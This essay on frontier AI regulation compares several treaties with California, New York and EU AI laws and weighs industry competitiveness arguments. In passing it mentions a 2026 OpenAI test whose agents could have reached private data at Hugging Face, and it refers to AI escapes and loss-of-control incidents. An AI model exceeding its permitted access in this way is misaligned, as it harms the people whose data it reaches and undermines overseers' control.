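The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, was partly a response to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. It covers civil nuclear power plants on land but not military reactors. Governments wanted old Soviet-designed plants made safer, but some countries depended on those plants for much of their electricity.

Article 6 requires a country to review the safety of its existing plants as soon as possible. Where necessary, the country must urgently make all "reasonably practicable" improvements. In British law, that phrase covers every improvement whose cost is not grossly disproportionate. If the necessary upgrade is impossible, the country "should" carry out plans to shut the plant as soon as practically possible. In timing the shutdown, it may consider the whole energy situation, possible alternatives, and the social, environmental and economic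 impact.

Suppose a reactor supplies 40% of a small country's electricity and its owner can't bring it up to standard. Closing it at once might leave hospitals without power in winter, so a two-year delay while the country builds a replacement could save lives. But the article's wording would also let the government cite lost exports and ask for ten years. The article sets no deadline and doesn't require any outside body to approve the delay. It does, however, limit economic considerations to the timing of the shutdown, so they can't make an unsafe plant acceptable. A frontier AI law could do the same by letting a regulator consider customers' dependence on a model when it sets the withdrawal date, but not when it decides whether the model is too dangerous to keep running.

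The Convention on Nuclear Safety has no inspectors and no penalties. Governments write reports on their own plants and question each other about them at review meetings, normally every three years. These reviews can embarrass a government, but the clearest cases of reactors being closed came from stronger pressure. Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia agreed to close Soviet-designed reactors as part of joining the EU, which also contributed to the cost.

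After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require countries to bring existing plants closer to the safety objectives for new ones. Several countries, including the United States, opposed the amendment, and in 2015 the convention's members adopted a nonbinding declaration instead. The EU had already adopted a binding directive with a similar aim in 2014, but like the convention, it requires only reasonably practicable improvements to older plants.

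### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Of the four treaties, only the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law deals with AI. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and countries outside Europe can also join it.

Under Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention, the treaty's principles apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each country must also address the risks from other private companies, but it may choose between applying the convention's principles and obligations to them and taking "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose. This choice made it easier for countries with different views on regulation to sign, but it also lets two members have quite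 different duties concerning the same frontier developer.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists the three declarations governments have made so far. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies, while Ukraine will take other appropriate measures. The EU will apply them through its AI Act, so the treaty adds little to the law a developer in Paris already follows. If the EU later weakened the Act, the treaty would constrain it somewhat, because the EU would still have to respect the treaty's purpose. But the treaty has no precise safety standard against which another member could measure the change.

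The convention's exemptions resemble those in the EU AI Act. It does not cover national defence at all. A country need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still respect international law. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's July 2026 test might have lost this exemption, since its agents could have reached people's private data at Hugging Face. The exemption depends on what the testing could do, so a developer would not keep it just by having planned to isolate the test.

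Members must also assess whether they need a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that they consider incompatible with human rights, but they do not have to impose one. The convention lists no dangerous capabilities, sets no compute threshold and provides for no inspections. Its aim is to protect rights, so it deals with catastrophic risk only where a catastrophe would also violate them.

The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but the EU is not a Council of Europe member. On 23 October the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, and only the EU had ratified it. Fifteen of the other signatories are Council of Europe members, so enough countries have signed to meet the requirement if their parliaments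 approve ratification. China and South Korea have not signed.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in a Hungarian business newspaper, gives two reasons for the delay. Ratification can require a vote in parliament, a legal review and new domestic rules, while signing is often much easier. Governments may also hesitate because the convention, once in force, would create a conference of members that could gradually develop shared expectations about what it requires. The article draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of a binding treaty but for now mainly lets governments express support. As Portfolio notes, signatories must already avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but a country can hardly breach that duty by waiting another year to regulate its AI companies.

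### The devices side by side

| Device | Chemical weapons | Ozone | Nuclear safety | Council of Europe AI convention | Current AI statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Tonnage, for declarations and routine inspections only | Low consumption per person earns a country more time | None by size | None | Compute, often with revenue |
| Exemption | Peaceful and protective purposes, law enforcement | Essential and critical uses; quarantine | Military reactors | Defence, national security, most research before release | Government or military use; some research and open models |
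| Qualifier | None in the ban | "Technically and economically feasible" | "Reasonably practicable" | "Appropriate" measures | "Proportionate", "appropriate", or the developer's own plan |
| Delay | Ten years to destroy stockpiles | About ten extra years for developing countries | Shutdown date may reflect economic impact | Not yet in force | Staggered starts; periods without fines |
| Verification | International inspectors | National data and expert review | Governments review each other's reports | Reports to other members | Company reports; outside audits in Illinois |
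| Outsiders | Limits on trade in listed chemicals | Trade bans | No measures | No measures | Foreign developers covered if they offer models locally |

The first two treaties combine firm bans with detailed concessions to industry, which cover particular tonnages, uses and dates and leave the bans themselves unchanged. In the nuclear and AI conventions, the main duty itself is worded flexibly, and no inspector or trade partner can insist on a strict reading. Most AI statutes are closer to the nuclear and AI conventions, although the EU can at least fine a developer.

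Deadlines slipped even under the firm treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention gave members until 2007 to destroy their stockpiles, with a possible extension to 2012, but the United States did not finish until 2023. Inspectors were present at its storage and destruction sites throughout, so other members could see that it was late but not cheating. The EU's sixteen-month delay for high-risk AI offers no such reassurance, because companies don't have to show that they are preparing in the meantime.

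National AI statutes cover foreign developers that enter the domestic market. A Chinese or American developer that offers its model in the EU must meet the same duties as a French one, so strict rules need not put the French company at a disadvantage in its home market. The rules may still put it at a disadvantage in other markets, and a national law can't prevent a foreign laboratory from training a dangerous model in-house.

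### Chemicals can be weighed

A chemical threshold in a treaty can last for decades, because thirty tonnes of phosgene are as dangerous today as they were in 1997, and two competent laboratories that test the same drum will agree on what it contains. The compute needed to train a dangerous AI model keeps falling as training methods improve, so a treaty threshold of 10^26 operations could be out of date before enough countries had ratified the treaty. Two laboratories may also disagree about what a model can do, because a capability can stay hidden until someone finds the right prompt or adds the right software tools.

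Inspectors can watch an owner destroy 100 tonnes of an illegal chemical, but watching a developer delete a model doesn't prove the model is gone, because the developer can keep a copy. Dangerous AI capabilities may also be harder to replace than CFCs were. Refrigerator makers could replace CFCs and still sell refrigerators, but the general ability that makes a frontier model valuable to a drug company may also make it useful to a poisoner.

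Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that compute can nevertheless serve some of the purposes in AI regulation that tonnage serves for chemicals. Governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it, but a large training run needs many advanced chips, a huge data centre and a great deal of electricity, all of which are physical things officials can count and inspect. Belfield reports that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between six and 59 manufacturers.

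He proposes an international agency to check national rules for frontier AI, backed by an agreement that a country without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips. As with the ozone treaty's trade bans, a country that stayed out to give its developers an advantage would lose what they need to compete. But while a ban on CFC exports helped protect the ozone layer whether or not the outsider joined, a ban on chip exports works only as long as the outsider can't make or smuggle good enough chips. It also gives a large country a strong reason to build its own chip industry.

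Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, reduced the need for concentrated computing power. Distillation already poses this problem, because a $6 million distilled model needs too few chips to be detected under such an agreement.

Inspectors could verify some things about AI with fair confidence, such as how many chips a data centre holds, whether a company ran the tests it promised, and whether it reported an escape on time. A treaty could set firm duties on these matters. It could leave judging which capabilities are dangerous to a body that can revise its criteria every year, much as the ozone treaty's members reviewed methyl bromide.

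## Does competitiveness explain and justify the narrower wording?

Whether competitiveness caused the narrower wording is a separate question from whether it justifies that wording. A legislature could weaken a duty because it wants to protect an industry and be wrong to do so, or it could have a good reason unrelated to competitiveness. Lobbyists also use "competitiveness" loosely. It can refer to the United States competing with China, California competing with Texas for jobs, or a developer wanting to spend less than its rivals. A company that objects to an expense has reason to describe it as a national loss.

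### Who asked for changes to SB 1047

Wiener made his main amendments to SB 1047 on 15 August 2024. A week earlier, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which develop or host open-source software, had urged him to change the bill to avoid harming the open-source community. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the amendments weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass the Assembly. Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill, explained the supporters' reasons for many of the amendments in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

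| Change | Supporters' reason | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| "Reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance" | Models behave unexpectedly, and nobody can foresee every harm | Lighter |
| Civil penalties only after harm or an imminent threat | Fear of premature enforcement | Lighter |
| No new Frontier Model Division | Too much bureaucracy | Lighter |
| No duties for anyone who spends under $10 million fine-tuning a covered model | Protection of open-source work | Lighter |
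| Specific tests recorded before release, not before training | Developers can't always plan tests that early | Lighter |
| Safety protocols and audit reports made public, with redactions | The division that would have received them was gone | Heavier |
| Binding rules for auditors | Independent and effective audits | Heavier |

Calvin wrote that the amendments were a response to people who wanted to protect California's "thriving and competitive AI ecosystem". But most of the reasons in the table would apply even if California had no rivals. For example, a developer that can't predict which tests it will need has the same problem whether or not China has AI companies. The protection for fine-tuning is the clearest economic concession, but the last two changes are hard to explain as cost-cutting.

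Wiener also removed a penalty for perjury, partly because of a misunderstanding about what perjury meant in the bill. Opponents had misrepresented the term, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024).

Anthropic (2024) told Newsom on 21 August that legislators had adopted many of its suggestions for SB 1047 and left out many others, and that it now thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Its main objection had been to officials writing detailed rules and enforcing them before any harm occurred, which it considered too rigid for such a young field. On the same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the amended bill. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, that a federal framework would help the United States keep its lead over China, and that SB 1047 would drive engineers out of California. The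 first argument is about federalism and the other two are about competitiveness, and the letter does not show which mattered most to the company.

### The reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024) noted early in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Besides warning about smaller models, he complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He also wanted a law based on empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. He mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation but rejected the view that California had no role in regulating national security risks. Rep. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who had opposed the bill, praised the veto because she wanted empirical evidence and a federal law (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*,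 2024).

Newsom's reasons called for a different law, and perhaps a wider one. But SB 53 still left out smaller models and added no test for high-risk settings. What it dropped were the duty of care, the audits and the shutdown requirement, all of which could have cost developers money or delayed a model. (Critics had also called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible, the Future of Privacy Forum notes, which is a separate reason to drop it.)

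Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* attributes Newsom's veto of SB 1047 to industry pressure. It adds that the expert group he then appointed mostly recommended policies like those he had just vetoed, except for legal liability. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*, 165 companies and organisations had registered opposition to SB 1047. Pressure is a plausible explanation because SB 53 addresses the industry's objections better than it addresses Newsom's. However, Newsom did get the analysis he had asked for before he signed a law.

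### The audit clause nobody admits to removing

SB 53 originally required independent audits from 2030, in keeping with the "trust but verify" approach endorsed in the expert group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The audit clause was removed in late August 2025, as the bill left the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides in private which bills go forward.

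Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the late changes came from talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener negotiated with TechNet, a trade group. His staff said they couldn't answer questions about who had made individual edits, and no one in the Capitol took credit for removing the audits. Transformer reports that companies were complaining privately about needless paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws. An audit could raise the first two concerns, so industry pressure is the most likely reason the audits were removed, but the public record doesn't prove it.

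OpenAI's own request is better documented. In August, OpenAI (2025) warned Newsom that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. It asked him to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 grants a much narrower version. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the state's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document instead, but only if it is at least as strict as SB 53.

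### Hochul's rewrite

In December 2025, Hochul proposed replacing the text of New York's RAISE Act with a near copy of SB 53, according to people who had seen the document and spoke to Axios (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). Her version would have removed key provisions that the technology industry opposed (Bloomberg Government, *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech*, 2025).

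Tech:NYC, which represents the city's technology companies, had publicly asked for alignment with California. Its president said that two similar state laws would amount to a national standard, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). Hochul gave much the same reason when she signed, citing a "unified benchmark" among leading technology states (IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). Dayen, a critic of the rewrite, points out that the same technology interests had recently held fundraisers for her. The fundraisers suggest that these interests had access to her, but not that she would have signed the original bill without them.

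The wish for uniform rules, which save companies money, doesn't fully explain the final deal. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the sponsors won back the 72-hour reporting deadline, more detailed safety plans and a new state office, but lost the ban on releasing unsafe models and the test based on computing costs. Hochul therefore accepted differences from California when they concerned information and oversight, but not when they could have kept a model off the market or covered more companies. One would expect this from a governor protecting an industry. But the ban was also the hardest provision to apply, because someone would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable, so doubts about enforcement could have led to the same deal.

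### The European talks of 2023

Competitiveness was a more open motive in the EU. In November 2023, near the end of negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. They argued that the Act should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. France and Germany also had national companies to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Mistral lobbied against binding rules for foundation models.

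The three governments got only part of what they wanted. The European Parliament insisted on binding duties, and the December 2023 agreement included them. The agreement kept codes as a way for companies to show that they comply. The governments' motive was clear, but it did not determine the outcome, because the Parliament had a veto.

### Where lawmakers kept or added duties

The differences between state laws fit an explanation based on local jobs better than one based on rivalry with China, though three states are too few to settle the matter. California, which hosts most of the leading frontier developers, dropped independent audits, and so did New York, which wants to attract more of these companies. Illinois kept audits, even though developers there face the same Chinese rivals as those in California. No leading frontier developer has its headquarters in Illinois, so the state had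 fewer jobs to lose.

The federal bills are harder to explain this way. Members of Congress represent the whole American industry, yet the FRONTIER Act includes audits, outside verifiers and emergency orders. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so they had probably written most of it already. The export controls that the government used against Anthropic in June more likely influenced the emergency powers, because the bill limits such improvised action. The attack could have influenced later proposals more, such as Trahan's November outline, which includes enforceable corrective orders. American companies were still competing with Chinese ones throughout these months, but real incidents had made it harder for lawmakers to dismiss the harm as speculative.

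Competitiveness is probably most important in explaining the high revenue thresholds and the loss of California's audits. It explains less about the change to the standard of care, for which supporters of SB 1047 had good legal reasons.

### The argument for narrowing, in four premises

The usual argument for lighter duties has four premises:

1. Safety duties cost enough to affect a developer's business.
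2. Rival developers are not bound by equally costly duties.
3. Work on AI therefore slows down or moves elsewhere.
4. The resulting loss is greater than the harm the duties would have prevented.

The argument needs all four premises. Someone who is 70% sure of the first, and 70% sure of each later one assuming the earlier ones are true, should be only 24% sure of the conclusion (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The strength of each premise also depends on the duty, so the argument can succeed against some clauses of a bill but not others.

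### What compliance costs

The best-known official figures for compliance costs come from the European Commission, which estimated in 2021 that meeting the AI Act's requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, or about 4% of its price, plus some expense for checking compliance. These figures are of little use for frontier models, because legislators added the duties for general-purpose models later. A frontier developer can also spread the cost of one safety framework over millions of customers.

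The thresholds in American laws limit how heavy the compliance burden can be. A compliance cost of $5 million a year would take 1% of revenue from the smallest company that owes SB 53's full duties. A company that only just meets the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending test spends about $333 million a year on AI, so the same cost would equal 1.5% of its development budget. The companies' statements suggest the burden is tolerable. Anthropic told Newsom that even SB 1047 probably presented a "feasible compliance burden". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic wrote a year later in support of SB 53 that the bill would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did.

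Delaying a release can cost a developer far more than paperwork does. A model with $2 billion in annual sales brings in about $330 million in 60 days, the longest review that the American AI Security Act would allow. If a newer model will replace it on a fixed date, the developer never recovers the sales lost to a delay. The first premise is therefore fairly strong against mandatory review before release, but weak against SB 53, which lets a company publish its transparency report on release day.

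Some changes to SB 53 hardly affected companies' costs. One made a loss of control reportable only if it causes an injury, which saves a company only the work of writing a report. Another cut the maximum fine, which saves nothing for a company that obeys the law. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups objected that even $1 million was excessive for a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. Legislators could have granted a correction period for honest mistakes and kept the higher fine for deliberate breaches.

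### Whether rivals escape

The second premise is only partly true, because foreign developers that sell in the EU, California or New York have the same duties as local ones. They avoid these duties only in other markets or by keeping a model in-house.

Narrow coverage can put domestic companies at the competitive disadvantage that its supporters want to avoid. Route Fifty notes that New York's original test, based on computing costs, would have covered companies in countries such as China, where revenues are generally lower. New York replaced it with a $500 million revenue test, a change the industry wanted. Under the new test, a Chinese developer with $200 million in revenue could sell a frontier model in New York without owing the main duties, while its largest American competitors would owe all of them.

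### Whether companies leave

Opponents of SB 1047 predicted that companies would leave California. The California Chamber of Commerce's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024) cites an analysis by the consultancy Encina Advisors, which concluded that substantial parts of the state's AI industry would close or move away. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) warned that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's global lead in technology. Because the bill was vetoed, nobody could test these forecasts. Moving would probably not have exempted a company that still offered its models in California.

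In a letter to Wiener that the House Science Committee Democrats published, Lofgren cited Meta's decision not to release advanced multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in Europe because of what she called "precautionary rules". This shows regulation can keep a product out of a market. But Meta's dispute at the time was mainly with European privacy regulators over training on users' data, not over safety duties, and the company did not leave Europe.

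The response to the EU's Code of Practice is better evidence about safety rules. By September 2025 most frontier companies, though not Meta, had signed it, according to Transformer, even though it requires more of them than SB 53 does. They apparently considered the European market worth the cost of complying. The code could still slow progress, since a company can stay in a market but release its models there later than elsewhere.

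Large estimates of AI's economic value don't fill this gap. The San Francisco Public Press cites a forecast from the Little Hoover Commission, a state watchdog, that AI could add more than $400 billion to California's economy by 2030. That figure covers the whole industry. Losing 1% of it would cost the state $4 billion, and nobody has shown that SB 53 costs even that much.

### Whether the loss exceeds the harm

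Suppose five companies each spend $5 million a year on compliance, $25 million in total. If the duties are meant to prevent a $100 billion disaster, they pay for themselves if they cut its annual probability by 0.025 percentage points, or one chance in 4,000. If each company also loses $330 million a year to a mandatory review, the total cost is about $1.7 billion, and the duties must cut the probability by nearly 1.7 percentage points to pay for themselves. Nobody can measure either reduction, but the larger one is much harder to believe.

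These figures leave out the industry's strongest argument, which OpenAI made in 2024. If a delay let China take the lead in AI, the United States could lose military and political influence as well as sales. A legislator who takes this argument seriously could reject a long review that looks worthwhile on the figures above. The argument is a much weaker reason to reject incident reports, because filing one does not slow research.

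### Trust, and the race between developers

Supporters of regulation reply that safety can make an industry more competitive. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) argue that many Americans don't trust AI and that swift legislation would restore trust and let American technology flourish. When Diane Dixon, a Republican legislator, asked how California could be sure it would not stifle innovation, Wiener answered that a disaster would provoke a reaction much harsher than his bill.

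Wiener's point is plausible, but there is little evidence that frontier safety laws build trust. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, told Transformer that mandatory disclosures about biological risks would not make the average American trust AI companies more. Banks and hospitals may care more than ordinary users, since they are accountable for the suppliers they choose.

A stronger reply is that a law can hold rival companies to the same rules, so that a developer doesn't lose sales by testing properly while others skip the tests. Anthropic used this argument in its letter supporting SB 53, warning that without the law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back on safety to compete. The company's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause development fits that warning. The argument works well for competition between American companies, but less well for competition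 with a Chinese developer that no American law reaches.

### What developers want from regulation

OpenAI has moved from opposing California's bills to asking for a stronger SB 53, and it has published a blueprint for a federal law with severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the obligations the blueprint lists are steps in a sequence, with prerequisites it doesn't state. If the auditing methods don't exist yet, a developer can support an audit requirement that will cost it little for years. Still, a company that publicly supports binding audits can't easily argue later that any audit would ruin it.

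Some employees go further than their employers. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. They said their companies were close to fully automating such research and that doing so would pose serious risks. They implicitly accepted part of the second premise by asking for international coordination, since a country that slowed down alone could fall behind.

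Large companies may also support rules because the rules burden their rivals. High thresholds reduce this danger for start-ups, and Anthropic noted that even SB 1047 would largely exempt smaller companies. But a law can still burden some large developers more than others. If one already spends $5 million a year on safety reports and another spends nothing, requiring the reports adds $5 million a year to the second developer's costs alone. Whether this is fair depends on whether the reports make anyone safer.

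Trade groups whose members include large technology companies made the opposite complaint about SB 53, that it exempted smaller developers with risky models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. The expert group's report supported this objection, since it had warned against thresholds based only on a company's size. Covering such developers would burden the large companies' rivals but also close a real gap, so the objection can be both self-interested and good policy.

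### Whether transparency is enough to start with

Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, defends disclosure as a first step. He calls it "evidence-generating policy", because legislators can use it to learn which harms need stricter rules. This is a good answer to Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis, and it places little burden on developers. But such a law only works if developers have to report the right evidence, and SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, one of the most informative incidents of 2026.

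Besides time to correct violations, the three industry trade groups that criticized SB 53 wanted more flexible deadlines for incident reports and no special whistleblower rules for AI companies. They also objected to having to justify redactions. More time to investigate could make an incident report more accurate, but it would leave other developers exposed to the same fault for longer.

Other critics want the government to decide how much safety is enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposes a framework in which the government would set binding standards, penalise companies that fell short and issue emergency orders, subject to prompt court review. In the final phase, the government would also assign a verifier to each kind of risk, so developers could no longer choose a lenient one. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for mandatory vetting before release, either by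 the federal body that evaluates AI models or by licensed private verifiers.

The case for narrower wording is weak against the first proposal if companies can meet the standards while they develop a model, because the main cost is then money they can afford. It is stronger against vetting before release, because an understaffed agency could delay a safe model for months. Third Way's proposal would be easier to defend with a firm deadline and enough staff to meet it.
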